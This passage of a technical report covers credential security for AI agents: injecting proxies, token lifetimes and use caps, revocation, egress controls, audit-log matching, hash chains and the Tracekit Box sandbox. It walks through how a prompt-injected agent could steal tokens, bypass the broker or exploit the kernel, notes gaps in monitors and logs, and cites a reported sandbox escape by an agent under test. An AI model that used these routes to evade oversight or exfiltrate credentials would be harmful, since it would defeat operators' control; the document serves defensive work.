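With ten runs per cell, the numbers are rough. Zero unsafe runs in ten is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 26%, and a gap as large as nine against five would appear by chance about one time in seven. The result for secrets in the environment is more convincing than ten runs would usually be, because code can't leak a variable that isn't in its environment.

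For the proxy, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports 16 probes of a sandbox whose credentials were kept in an outside vault. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed, but the probes looked only where people normally leave secrets. A request to GitHub still succeeded as a logged-in user, although the code supplied no credential.

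*Caging the Agents* describes another injecting proxy, which also limits the rate, destinations and size of requests, slowing bulk copying. But it runs as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's pod. gVisor and Kata isolate whole pods, so the sidecar shares gVisor's user-space kernel or Kata's guest kernel with the attacker's script, and a flaw in that kernel could expose the keys. A proxy in a separate pod would not share that kernel.

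### How much a short lifetime helps

If a token lasts T seconds and someone steals it at a random moment, it has T/2 seconds left on average. That is 1,800 seconds for a one-hour token, 450 for AWS's 15-minute minimum, and 30 for a one-minute token.

Halving a token's lifetime halves the average exposure but doubles the load on the broker. If 10,000 agents each renew a token every T seconds, the broker must issue 10,000/T tokens a second, which is about 2.8 with hourly tokens, 11 with 15-minute tokens and 167 with one-minute tokens.

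A hijacked agent's script can wait for the next token and copy it on arrival, with its whole lifetime left. The average remaining lifetime is a reasonable assumption for a token that leaks by accident, perhaps in an error report, but not for one stolen this way.

A script can also make many calls before a one-minute token expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures the possible damage as the call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. A person who clicks once a second can make 60 calls in that minute. A program making 100 calls a second can make 6,000, and one making 10,000 a second can make 600,000. Many services limit how fast a client may call them, so real numbers will often be lower. The language model's speed doesn't limit the attacker, however, because the script can make its calls without waiting for the model.

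Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used instead. If a credential permits 50 calls, the agent has to ask for another after using them. Once the issuer decides to cut the agent off, the agent can make only the calls it has left, however fast it works. In a simulation at 100 calls per time step, a token that expired after 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, a revocation notice that took five steps to arrive allowed 500, and the cap allowed 50. Those totals follow directly from the settings, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real services would behave.

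The cap adds little delay. If each renewal takes 50 milliseconds, allowing 50 uses per credential adds an average of one millisecond per call. But GitHub's and AWS's temporary credentials don't have a use limit, so a proxy would have to count the uses. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten hijacked agents could make 500 calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of two purchasing agents that may each buy one item and together buy two when their user wanted only one. To enforce a shared limit, the system has to check what is left and reserve it in a single step, so that two agents can't both take the last item.

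A hijacked agent limited to fifty calls can still delete fifty branches, and one call may be enough to delete a repository. A short credential lifetime and a low call cap are no substitute for a scope that excludes deletion.

### When the hijacked agent can renew

A hijacked agent can't extend one of Hartman's tokens, but it can request another. If the policy allows each request, the attacker keeps receiving valid tokens. Over a two-hour session, that could mean 120 one-minute tokens or two one-hour tokens, and either way the attacker has two hours of access.

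Frequent credential renewal helps only if the broker sometimes refuses it. Kasselman and colleagues treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation, because each renewal gives the issuer a chance to check the agent and its environment again. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, which the issuer cancels by refusing to refresh them.

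Suppose the operator notices the hijacking after 20 minutes and tells the broker to stop issuing tokens. With one-minute tokens, the attacker's access lasts 20.5 minutes on average and 21 at most, compared with 50 and 80 minutes for one-hour tokens. The shorter lifetime cuts the average by about half an hour, but access still lasts at least 20 minutes unless the operator notices sooner.

A broker can refuse to issue credentials even when no attack has been detected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should end an agent's access. They include detected injections, leaked credentials and unusual call patterns, but also the end of the task, a cancelled workflow, and a change of model or prompt. For the failing test, the broker could stop issuing tokens once the pull request exists, or after half an hour if it never appears. It could also refuse a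 second request for a data file that the agent needs to read only once. Such rules are much easier to write for a narrow task than for a general assistant, whose requests are hard to predict.

Under the proxy arrangement there is no token to renew, and the attacker's access lasts until someone ends the session.

### Revoking access before it expires

Revoking a token cancels it before its expiry time, but a service may continue to accept it. A service that verifies signed tokens with the issuer's public key does not need to contact the issuer, so it may not receive notice of the revocation. It can check with the issuer that each token is still valid, which OAuth calls introspection, but that adds a network trip to every request. Many services therefore cache the result for a while, and can keep using a cached approval after the token is revoked. Hartman accepts that this delay will always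 exist when a minted token goes to a service that caches its decisions.

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for systems to notify each other of security events, so that they don't have to keep checking for them. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025. A transmitter sends signed event messages, and receivers act on them. A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events, which include a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed risk level. It covers "human or robotic users".

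After an agent is hijacked, the broker could send a session-revoked event that identifies the agent's session and when it was revoked. The broker could also include a short explanation for administrators and note that a policy triggered the event. A storage service that received the event would end the session and discard its cached approval. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to stop using cached tokens and decisions that a notice has made invalid, but subscribing to the notices is optional. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets the minimum features that different companies' products need to exchange these events.

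A system can receive a revocation event without acting on it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studied this problem on a test system of 16 AWS machines. Eight gateways controlled access to a file service and a database. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for passing it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the traffic from one receiver to its gateways and left everything else working.

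The receiver accepted the event, stored it and reported success to Keycloak. Its four gateways never received the revocation, so they let through all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225. This happened in all 30 rounds. When delivery worked, no calls got through. About half the calls got through because four of the eight gateways were cut off, so the share doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. The result does show that an administrator's screen could report a successful revocation while half the gateways were still letting calls through.

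Liu and colleagues repeated the test with an unmodified agent that chose its own calls across ten tasks. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the revocation. With the fault, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes to files and databases. They conclude that revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the target services finds no further changes. An expiry time limits the damage from such a fault, because a gateway that never receives the revocation notice still rejects an expired token.

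Even a complete revocation may not stop work that the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may have produced another token, started a queued job, or authorised an operation that won't check the token again before it finishes. In the example, revoking the GitHub token wouldn't stop a build that the attacker's branch had already started. It also wouldn't retrieve data, because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out, nobody can recall information that a recipient already has.

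Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed kill switch, a single action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pods, cuts off their network access and ends their gateway sessions. Podala Narasimha says revoking the identity is enough even if a pod keeps running, because every path out of the agent goes through a gateway. The results from Liu and colleagues add the condition that every gateway has to apply the change. Cutting the pod's network access as well gives some protection when one doesn't.

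### Closing the ways around the broker

A broker can refuse only the requests that go through it. If the script finds another credential, or another route to GitHub, none of the broker's scopes, expiry times or approvals apply. Hartman rates this kind of bypass as a high-severity threat and says the agent's cooperation is not enough to prevent it, because a hijacked agent will try to call services directly. The operator has to close at least four routes around the broker.

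The first is open egress. Podala Narasimha starts by denying all traffic in both directions, then allows only what the agent needs, such as the gateway and the model's address. Sandboxes for generated code normally get no outside access at all. The rules have to use hostnames because the addresses behind a name like `api.github.com` change, and Kubernetes' own network policies can't filter by hostname. Support differs between clouds:

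- Google's service has a policy type for hostnames. It requires a particular version of Google's network software and covers at most 50 addresses per name.
- Microsoft's service offers hostname filtering as a paid add-on, and Microsoft warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod.
- Amazon's own network plug-in can't filter by hostname, so the operator has to install other software, such as Cilium, or force all traffic through a proxy.

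A hostname rule doesn't distinguish between accounts, so it won't stop a script from uploading the developer's code to GitHub with the attacker's own key. Stopping the upload requires a proxy that replaces the login header, as Vercel's does.

Even AI companies with large security budgets can get egress controls wrong. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026 after an agent under test got internet access from a sandbox meant to prevent it.

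A hijacked agent can also bypass the broker by getting credentials for the machine's own role from the cloud metadata address. A default-deny egress policy should block this address too, but the operator should check from inside a sandbox, particularly on Azure. Pods that use the host's network need special care because network policies usually don't apply to them.

Mounted tokens are easier to deal with. The hardened pod omits the Kubernetes token, but some services mount cloud identity tokens as files in the same way, so the operator should check for those too. If the sandbox has a projected token for the broker, the broker must treat any request made with it as possibly coming from the attacker.

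Finally, the agent must not be able to reach the vault that holds the long-lived credentials. Hartman requires that the agent have no network route to the vault, no permission to read its secrets and no access to credential files.

Hartman also wants network rules to block direct traffic between the agent and any service the broker covers. Such rules suit a proxy better than the minted tokens Hartman prefers, because an agent with a minted token calls GitHub directly. An operator who mints tokens has to leave that route open, and any other GitHub key the script finds will work there. Hartman suggests adding a sidecar, in effect a small proxy, that checks that outgoing requests carry a token from the broker. The operator can also look for GitHub calls that don't match the broker's logs, but only after the calls have happened.

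Closing every route may be impossible on a shared development machine without container isolation, because the script may find keys in another program's configuration files or memory. Hartman lists such machines among the remaining risks.

### A walkthrough with malicious code

Podala Narasimha works through an attack on a sandbox that combines several of these controls. Planted text leads the agent to write a script that looks for a Kubernetes token, then tries to exploit the kernel. It meets four obstacles:

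1. The pod has no token to read.
2. Tetragon, a tool that monitors system calls, kills any process that tries to open the token's usual path.
3. The script's system calls go to gVisor's user-space kernel or Kata's guest kernel, so an exploit for the host's kernel also has to get past one of those.
4. The sandbox has no egress, so the script can't download more attack code or send out what it finds.

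Podala Narasimha concludes that the remaining risk is a flaw in gVisor or Kata itself. The walkthrough is a reasoned argument, not a test. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and leaves measuring them to future work.

The second obstacle probably wouldn't work as described. Tetragon runs in the host's kernel, where the path that a script opens under gVisor or Kata isn't visible. A monitor would have to run inside Kata's virtual machine or get its information from gVisor. The attack still fails in the walkthrough because there's no token to find, but the operator shouldn't count on an alert.

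The fourth obstacle is harder to keep in place for the agent fixing the test because that agent has to install a missing library. If the operator opens a route to the public package registry, the attacker can publish a package there and have the script download it. The operator can avoid this by including the library in the sandbox's image or by using a private registry that holds only packages the team has approved, but someone then has to add each new library before an agent can use it.

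## What token issuance logs can prove

When an operator learns that somebody hijacked an agent, they need to find out what the attacker reached. An investigator can start with the broker's issuance log, which records every request for a credential and the broker's answer. If the operator meets some conditions, the investigator can use this log to show what the agent was able to do. Showing what the agent did also requires a use log, the target service's own record of what happened with the credential.

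### One record, field by field

Hartman's broker specification, CB4A, sets out a format for the log. For the invented token that lets the agent read the test's data file, the issuance record could look like this:

```json
{
  "event_type": "issuance",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
  "agent_spiffe_id": "spiffe://example.com/agent/dev-42/session-7f3d",
  "envelope_hash": "9c41...",
  "decision": "approved",
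  "decision_tier": "auto",
  "credential_scope": ["read:test-data/data.csv"],
  "credential_ttl_seconds": 60,
  "target_service": "storage",
  "target_action": "object.read",
  "approver_identity": "auto",
  "correlation_id": "req-2051"
}
```

| Fields | What they establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| `event_type`, `timestamp` | the broker issued a credential at noon by its own clock | whether the agent received or used it |
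| `agent_spiffe_id` | which agent session made the request | whose instructions that session was following |
| `envelope_hash` | whether a stored copy of the request is the original | what the request contained, if nobody kept a copy |
| `decision`, `decision_tier`, `approver_identity` | that the policy or a named person approved it | whether that person understood it |
| `credential_scope`, `credential_ttl_seconds` | the most the credential should permit, and for how long | whether the service enforces those limits |
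| `target_service`, `target_action` | the service and action named in the request | what the agent did there |
| `correlation_id` | which of the broker's records concern the same request | which of the service's records do |

The scope and lifetime are the most useful fields after a hijacking because they show the most access the session's tokens could have allowed. An investigator who adds up the records might find that the session could read one data file for a minute and write to one repository for an hour. The investigator would then not need to search the other thirty-nine buckets.

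That limit is reliable only if the agent had no credentials from anywhere else, the broker recorded every credential it issued, and each record describes the credential that the service actually created. If a GitHub token lasts an hour but the broker logs the requested 60 seconds, the log understates the attacker's access by 59 minutes. The broker should instead record the expiry and permissions returned with the token.

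The second claim, that the log shows what the agent did, is much weaker. Hartman's format includes a `usage` event, but the broker isn't involved when an agent uses a minted token, so the record of that use has to come from the service or a proxy in between.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from September, separates evidence of what an agent was permitted to do from evidence of what it did. Authorization transition records cover each change in an agent's permissions, from the first grant to revocation or expiry. Read in order, they show what the agent was permitted to do at any moment. Action records are made where an action takes effect, and describe the request as the service received it rather than as the agent reported it. The draft also has records for delegation between agents and for conversations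 with users. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that ordinary logs often have the opposite gap from an issuance log, since they might contain an entry such as "payment executed" with nothing to connect it to the person who approved the payment.

### What AIMS requires

The AIMS draft sets a minimum for the contents of an audit record. Kasselman (2026) and colleagues require each deployment to record:

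- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it is acting for, if there is one
- the resource or tool it is trying to use
- the action it requested and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- the security checks or risk level that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedy, and the reason for it

Hartman's format covers most of this. It has no field for the security checks or the reason for a revocation, though the approval tier gives a hint about the checks. It identifies the user only through the user ID in the agent's SPIFFE ID.

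Neither list includes an identifier for the token itself. The `jti` in Hartman's proposed tokens has no counterpart in the log, so an operator who wants to match issuance with use will have to add it. Elsewhere in their draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services log token identifiers or hashes instead of whole tokens. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, which changes if the data changes.)

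The draft also requires that audit records be tamper-evident and that deployments be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour. It leaves the retention period to each deployment's policy.

### Matching tokens with their use

An investigator can join the two logs once both contain the token ID. The table shows six invented cases from the same agent session. Every token lasts 60 seconds and allows only reads of `data.csv`.

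| Token ID | Broker's issuance log | Storage service's use log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b81e07c4` | issued at 12:00:00 | read `data.csv` at 12:00:04 | used within scope |
| `5d20fa91` | issued at 12:03:00 | nothing | never used |
| `e47b3c08` | nothing | read `customers.csv` at 12:05:30 | no matching issuance |
| none | refused permission to delete `data.csv` at 12:06:10 | nothing | refused by the broker |
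| `77c1ee5a` | issued at 12:08:00 | refused a read of `customers.csv` at 12:08:20 | refused by the service |
| `0fa6d913` | issued at 12:10:00 | read `data.csv` at 12:11:45 | used 45 seconds after expiry |

The read at 12:00:04 is what the developer would expect. It shows that somebody used the session's token for its intended purpose, but not that the developer still controlled the session. A hijacked agent that read the file to copy it into a public pull request would leave the same two records.

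The unused token has many innocent explanations, such as a script that crashed before it reached the file. If the service's log is complete, that token did no harm and can't do any now. A session that leaves dozens of unused tokens is more suspicious, because it may be collecting access that its task doesn't need.

The read of `customers.csv` at 12:05:30 is the most serious entry. The service accepted a token that the broker has no record of issuing, so either the broker lost a record or somebody else could create valid tokens. If the use log had shown an ordinary long-lived key instead, the most likely explanation would be that the script found the key and bypassed the broker. In all these cases, the investigator can no longer treat the issuance log as an upper limit on what the session could do, and has to search more widely.

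The broker's refusal has no token ID because the broker never issued a token, so the investigator has to find the refusal through the agent's identity or the correlation ID. Fixing a failing test doesn't involve deleting its data, so the request suggests that the agent was hijacked or badly confused. The session's next actions are worth checking, since an attacker who fails at the broker may look for another way in.

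The refused read at 12:08:20 shows that the narrow scope worked and that somebody with the session's token tried to read a file outside the task. For the late read at 12:11:45, the investigator needs to find out whether the service failed to check the expiry time, relied on a cached approval, or had a clock out of sync with the broker's.

The database query must keep unmatched records from both logs. An inner join returns only matching pairs, so it would drop a read with no issuance, the record the investigator most needs to see. A manual search can miss the same record if it starts from issuance. AWS's procedure for tracing a privileged session begins with the event that issued its credentials, and an investigator who only works forwards from that event will never find a credential that the broker didn't issue.

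Hartman recommends running this comparison continuously and alerting on any credential use with no matching entry in the broker's log. Hartman also suggests planting canary credentials in the vault. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is a warning sign, and the operator doesn't need to match it to a log entry.

### Identifiers in Kubernetes and AWS

Kubernetes already supports matching the use of a service account token to the record of its issuance. *KEP-4193*, the proposal behind the feature, explains that the cluster's API server puts a random ID in each token. The server writes this ID to the audit log as `issued-credential-id` when it issues the token, and as `credential-id` when someone uses the token to call the Kubernetes API. The feature became a permanent part of Kubernetes in version 1.32.

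In the proposal's example, an administrator named Bob notices strange requests from an unfamiliar service account. He copies the token's ID from one of those requests and searches for the event that issued the token to find out who requested it. If that requester also used a token, Bob can repeat the search until he reaches the start of the chain.

The audit log also records refused requests. According to Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations*, one annotation marks each request as `allow` or `forbid`, and another can give the reason. A third marks events that the server cut short because they were too large, so an investigator can tell that part of the record is missing.

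These records cover calls to the Kubernetes API. If the agent uses a projected token to identify itself to the broker, Kubernetes records the token's issuance, but the broker has to record its use. The broker should log the ID of the Kubernetes token beside the ID of the credential it issues in return, so that an investigator can trace the credential back to the token.

Google's managed Kubernetes service can add a third log for operators who manage their own signing keys. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* describes how to trace a token:

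1. The Kubernetes API log gives the ID of the token that somebody used.
2. The identity issuance log has an entry with the same ID and a hash of the data that Google's key service had to sign.
3. The key service's log shows which key signed that hash.

The third log would help with a case like the read of `customers.csv`. If someone used the real signing key to create a token outside the normal issuing process, the key service should have a signing record with no matching issuance record. Google keeps the issuance logs for 400 days, and an operator who needs them for longer has to copy them elsewhere.

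In AWS, the ID of a temporary access key serves as a token ID. AWS explains that CloudTrail, its log of API calls, records each AssumeRole request with the new key's ID and expiry time, but not the secret part of the key. Records of later calls made with the key also include its ID. They identify the role but not the user or program that assumed it, so a broker that uses one role for every agent needs another way to tell agents apart, such as including the agent's session ID in the role session's name.

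An agent might use one role to assume another, and each step creates a new key ID. Following these IDs used to be the main way to trace such activity, but Griggs, writing for the security company Red Canary, notes that there are known ways for attackers to break the trail. AWS offers a more durable label called source identity. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* says that nobody can change it after it is set, and that it stays attached to everything done in the session. It also carries over when one role assumes another, and AWS denies any request to replace it. If the broker sets it to `session-7f3d`, that value will appear in the records no matter how many roles the attacker assumes.

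CloudTrail doesn't log reads of individual files in a storage bucket unless the operator turns on data events. Without data events, the log for the agent fixing the test would show that the keys were issued but not that the agent read `data.csv`, so every token would look unused. CloudTrail also leaves out some failed attempts. When a broker in one AWS account asks for a role in the account that owns the bucket and AWS refuses, the refusal doesn't appear in the bucket account's log.

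### Where the matching fails

When agents share a key behind a proxy, every line of the service's log has the same key ID, so the investigator has to match it with the proxy's log by time, address and action. Those details won't distinguish two agents that read the same file within a second of each other. The proxy could add a unique request ID, if the service records it. Fetching a separate token for each call also solves the problem, but reusing a token for several sandboxes recreates it.

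Some services don't log any token identifier. The investigator can use the agent's identity and the time instead, which works for an agent that makes three calls an hour but not for one that makes a hundred a second. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant pass along a shared trace ID, either inside the token or in a header of the web request, and copy it into its own records. They acknowledge a privacy risk, because the same ID would let separate services connect a user's activities. They suggest encrypting the ID so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different ID for each service. The field names in their draft are still placeholders.

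Clock differences matter more as token lifetimes get shorter. If the storage service's clock was a minute fast, the read recorded at 12:11:45 happened at 12:10:45, while the token was valid. With an hour-long token, the same error would matter only in the last minute. An investigator should add the largest plausible clock error to the expiry time before treating a use as late. The JWT standard also lets services accept a token for a short time after expiry to allow for such differences. This allowance is usually no more than a few minutes, but that can be longer than a one-minute token's official lifetime.

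The service may also be dishonest or careless. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the systems involved work together to hide something.

### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who breaks into the broker will probably want to change its log too. Hartman therefore requires the log to be in a separate part of the system, where neither of the broker's two components can alter or delete existing entries. The log uses write-once storage, such as a cloud storage bucket with a lock that blocks deletion. This protects records after they arrive, but it also preserves any that were already false.

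A hash chain makes changes detectable. The first record gets a hash, and each later hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(r₁), and hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) for every later record

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If an attacker changes the third of a hundred records, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the ninety-seven that follow. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute those hashes. Such an attacker can also delete the last ten records without recomputing anything, because the remaining ninety still form a valid chain. To catch either change, somebody else must have kept a copy of a hash that the attacker replaced or deleted.

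Hartman's draft is inconsistent about when an operator needs a hash chain. The audit log section says that hash chaining verifies the log's integrity, but the feature lists include it only at the highest of the three deployment levels. The minimum version has an append-only log without a hash chain.

A Merkle tree makes it practical to check a single record in a large log. The log software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash remains. This root hash depends on every record in the tree. The software makes a checkpoint by signing the root hash together with the number of records. To confirm that one record is in a tree of 5,978 records, an auditor needs at most 13 other hashes instead of the whole log. The auditor can also check that the log only had records added between two checkpoints, with the earlier records unchanged.

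Checkpoints are also small enough to give to outsiders. A witness is an independent party that signs each checkpoint and keeps a copy. If the operator later rewrites an old record, the new root hash won't match the one the witness signed. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend a public or shared transparency log for a similar purpose. The log returns a receipt for each record, and from then on nobody can deny that the record existed or show different auditors different versions. Neither a witness nor a transparency log can verify that a record was true when it arrived or detect changes made before then.

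### Who holds the signing key

Signatures also prevent an attacker without the signing key from producing a valid new record, but whoever holds the key can sign a false one. Suppose a company's broker signs its own log and an auditor asks whether the company gave an agent access to customer data. Valid signatures show that nobody without the key altered the log, but the company holds the key and could have signed false records.

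*Tracekit Box*, the open-source sandbox whose proxy injects credentials, reports this separately from whether the record is intact. Its signer is a program on the host machine that the agent's code can't reach. Who else could forge a record depends on how the operator runs it:

| How the signer runs | Who could sign a false record |
|---|---|
| under the same user account as the sandbox software | any program running under that account |
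| under its own account on the same machine | the machine's administrator, or anyone who controls that account |
| inside an automated GitHub job | the job itself |

With a witness on another machine, the people in the second row could still sign a false record, but they couldn't rewrite it unnoticed once the witness had signed a checkpoint.

The same principle applies to an agent that keeps its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that such a log can be useful for monitoring but can't be used to settle a dispute with an outsider, because the agent is the party under investigation. They call for a separate service to sign and store the records.

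### What happens when logging stops

If the broker keeps issuing tokens while its log is down, the log no longer shows the most that agents could have done, and an investigator may not be able to tell that entries are missing. Hartman's broker therefore issues no tokens while its log is down, a policy known as failing closed.

Requiring a working log makes the broker less available. If the broker's policy component, delivery component and vault each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the broker will be down for about 26 hours a year. Adding an equally reliable log as a requirement raises that to about 35 hours.

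An outage also pressures staff to create an unofficial way around the broker, which Hartman rates as a high-severity threat. The specification offers an official emergency procedure. Two people must approve it, it expires after 30 minutes by default, and someone must review it afterwards. But it bypasses only the policy component and still writes to the log, so it doesn't help when the log has failed. An operator who can't accept this limitation could run a second log in another location.

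Tracekit Box follows the same principle with some exceptions:

- It won't start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run without records.
- If the signer stops answering, Box refuses every new command and connection.
- If Box can't save an essential record, such as the use of a secret, it stops the sandbox and records that something is missing. Up to 4,096 essential records can wait in a queue, so a brief delay doesn't have this effect.
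- If Box can't record how a command ended, it counts the loss and lets the sandbox continue.

Box also records at most 20 of its own refusals per second for each sandbox, then writes a summary with a count, so a script can't flood the log by repeatedly requesting a forbidden address. The strictest rule is that if Box's main program crashes, the developer can't export that sandbox's record or use Box to apply the agent's changes, so an hour of good work may be lost along with the evidence.

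### Tracekit Box's signed record

Tracekit Box's signer must approve each command started from the host, each outgoing connection and each file that Box writes back to the developer's project. It signs a record of the decision before the action and another of the result. Box also records each use of a secret, each blocked attempt to leak one and each model call that its proxy can read.

The proxy adds the credential and forwards the request itself, so one log covers both the grant and its use, and there's no need to match token IDs. But this log lacks some details that the service's log would contain. A secret-use record has only the secret's name and the host, so opening a pull request and deleting a branch on GitHub would produce the same entry.

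The developers ran 13 end-to-end checks on real hardware in October 2026, and all of them passed in a total of 28.5 seconds:

| What they tested | Checks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| commands | 4 | the signer refused a command that would have shut it down |
| files copied into the sandbox | 1 | the project's `.env` file stayed outside |
| network access | 4 | a connection to an unlisted site waited for approval and then failed |
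| secrets | 2 | the proxy blocked a placeholder in the wrong header |
| changes to the project | 1 | a new file and an edit both appeared in the patch |
| the signed record | 1 | a run with 64 records passed verification after export |

Each check tries only one typical case.

The developers also published the record of a demonstration run. A person typed the commands by hand, installing some software, trying an unlisted website and the cloud metadata address, and then making a request to GitHub with an injected token. The run produced 102 signed records:

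| Record | Number |
|---|---|
| decisions about commands | 7 |
| decisions about connections | 39 |
| results of those commands and connections | 46 |
| the sandbox's settings and state | 3 |
| connections that Box itself refused | 2 |
| outcome of a request for approval | 1 |
| use of a secret | 1 |
| start and end of the run | 3 |

Anyone with the exported files can verify them offline. The verification program checked all 102 signatures and the hash chain, and confirmed that the first and last records were in a signed Merkle tree. The GitHub token doesn't appear in the files. The export replaces the content of observations, such as the use of a secret, with a keyed hash, so an outside auditor may have to ask the operator for the original text.

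The signer's standard rules allowed all 39 connections but flagged every one as worth reviewing, so the flags would not help a reviewer find the one unusual connection among the software downloads.

No witness had signed the checkpoint, and the signer ran under the same account as Box, which is the weakest arrangement. The verification program therefore reported that the record was intact but gave it the lowest level of assurance. Every record the developers have published is at this level. Box can't yet use a signer on another machine. Readers also have to trust the operator's claim that the record came from a real sandbox.

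Box doesn't record what happens inside the virtual machine, which is its biggest limit for agents that write code. In the demonstration, the record contains the full command for the GitHub request because a person typed it from outside. If an agent puts the same request in a script with a hundred other commands, the record contains one decision to run the script and any connections the script made. *Tracekit Box* proposes adding a sensor inside the virtual machine and comparing its reports with the host's records. The sensor would run beside the attacker's code, which could stop it or feed it false information.

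## What the CIS Benchmarks check and miss

An investigator can trace a Kubernetes token only if the cluster was already keeping an audit log, and the API server doesn't keep one until an operator sets it up. The CIS Benchmarks are checklists of settings like this that let an auditor compare a cluster with published advice.

### How an item is built

Experts in fields such as consulting, software development, auditing and law decide each Benchmark's contents by consensus, and keep reviewing comments after it is published. Version 1.9.0 of the Kubernetes Benchmark (CIS, 2024) defines the parts of an item. One example is item 5.1.6, which covers the Kubernetes token. Tenable's *5.1.6 Ensure that Service Account Tokens are only mounted where necessary* reproduces most of it, and Trend Micro gives the audit step from the matching item in the Benchmark for Google's managed service, GKE.

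| Part | Content for this item |
|---|---|
| Assessment status | automated |
| Profile | Level 1 |
| Rationale | an attacker who takes over one pod could use its token to gain more privileges |
| Audit | look for `automountServiceAccountToken: false` on pods and service accounts, except where the program needs the Kubernetes API |
| Remediation | add the setting where it is missing |
| Impact | pods without a token can use only the parts of the API that are open to anyone |
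| Default | every pod gets a token |

An item's profile shows how demanding it is. Level 1 items should be practical, have a clear security benefit and not make the product much harder to use. Level 2 adds more items to those in Level 1.

Each item's assessment status is either automated or manual. A script can pass or fail an automated item, but a person has to do at least part of the check for a manual one. CIS marks 70 of the 130 items in version 1.9.0 as automated. Most of those concern the cluster's own components, such as file permissions and the API server's start-up options. In the chapter on policies, which covers what pods may do, only six of the 35 items are automated, and all six concern permissions and service accounts. A cluster could therefore pass every automated check without anyone having looked at whether it admits privileged pods.

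Even an automated item can depend on judgement. The audit step above makes an exception for programs that need the Kubernetes API, and a script can't tell which ones do. Trend Micro's commands also list only the pods and service accounts that have the setting turned off. If an operator forgot to turn it off for the agent's pod, the auditor has to notice that the pod is missing from the list. Listing every pod that has a Kubernetes token mounted would be more direct.

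### Versions and numbering

Operators should cite an item with its Benchmark and version, because item numbers and contents change between versions. CIS (2026) announced new versions of the Benchmarks for Kubernetes and for the managed Kubernetes services from Amazon (EKS) and Microsoft (AKS) in June. CIS (2025) listed a new version of the Docker Benchmark the previous August.

| Benchmark | Version | Kubernetes versions it covers |
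|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 2.0.1 | 1.34 and 1.35 |
| EKS | 2.0.0 | 1.34 and 1.35 |
| AKS | 2.0.0 | 1.32 to 1.34 |
| Docker | 1.8.0 | none, as it covers Docker itself |

CIS also publishes a separate Benchmark for EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages more of the cluster. Managed services need their own Benchmarks partly because their customers can't configure every part of the cluster. CIS warns that the chapter on the control plane, the central programs that run a cluster, may not apply where a third party manages those programs.

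Item numbers can mislead because they change between versions and differ between benchmarks. Cloudaware's *6.10.4 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads (Not Scored)* traces the advice to use GKE Sandbox, Google's version of gVisor, from item 6.10.4 in version 1.0.0 of the GKE Benchmark to 5.10.3 in version 1.8.0. Its status also changed from not scored to automated. The item on service account tokens is 5.1.6 in version 1.9.0 of the Kubernetes Benchmark and 4.1.5 in version 1.9 of the GKE Benchmark.

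Scanners can check a cluster against a Benchmark written for Kubernetes releases several versions older. GoLinuxCloud's *Audit Kubernetes Against the CIS Benchmark with kube-bench* shows this with version 0.15.6 of kube-bench, a widely used scanner, on a Kubernetes 1.36 cluster. The scanner has no Benchmark for 1.36, so it falls back to CIS version 1.12, which covers Kubernetes 1.32 to 1.34. Kubermatic's *Benchmark on Kubernetes 1.33 with KubeOne 1.11.2* reports results for a Kubernetes 1.33 cluster against CIS version 1.23, which is older than version 1.12 because CIS once numbered its editions to match Kubernetes. Auditors should therefore ask which edition a scanner used before looking at the score.

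### The items that matter for agents

Version 1.9.0 has no item specifically about AI agents, but many of its items limit what a hijacked agent can do.

| Subject | Items in version 1.9.0 | What they make harder for a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts | 5.1.5, 5.1.6 | using Kubernetes permissions meant for another program |
| Creating pods and tokens | 5.1.4, 5.1.13 | starting a less confined pod, or issuing itself a new token |
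| Privileged pods, host namespaces and capabilities | 5.2.2 to 5.2.10 | taking over the host without a kernel exploit |
| Network policies | 5.3.1, 5.3.2 | reaching other pods and outside addresses |
| Secrets | 5.4.1, 5.4.2 | finding passwords in its environment |
| Seccomp and security settings | 5.7.2, 5.7.3 | attacking rarely used parts of the kernel |
| API audit logging | 1.2.16 to 1.2.19, 3.2.1, 3.2.2 | using the Kubernetes API without leaving a record |

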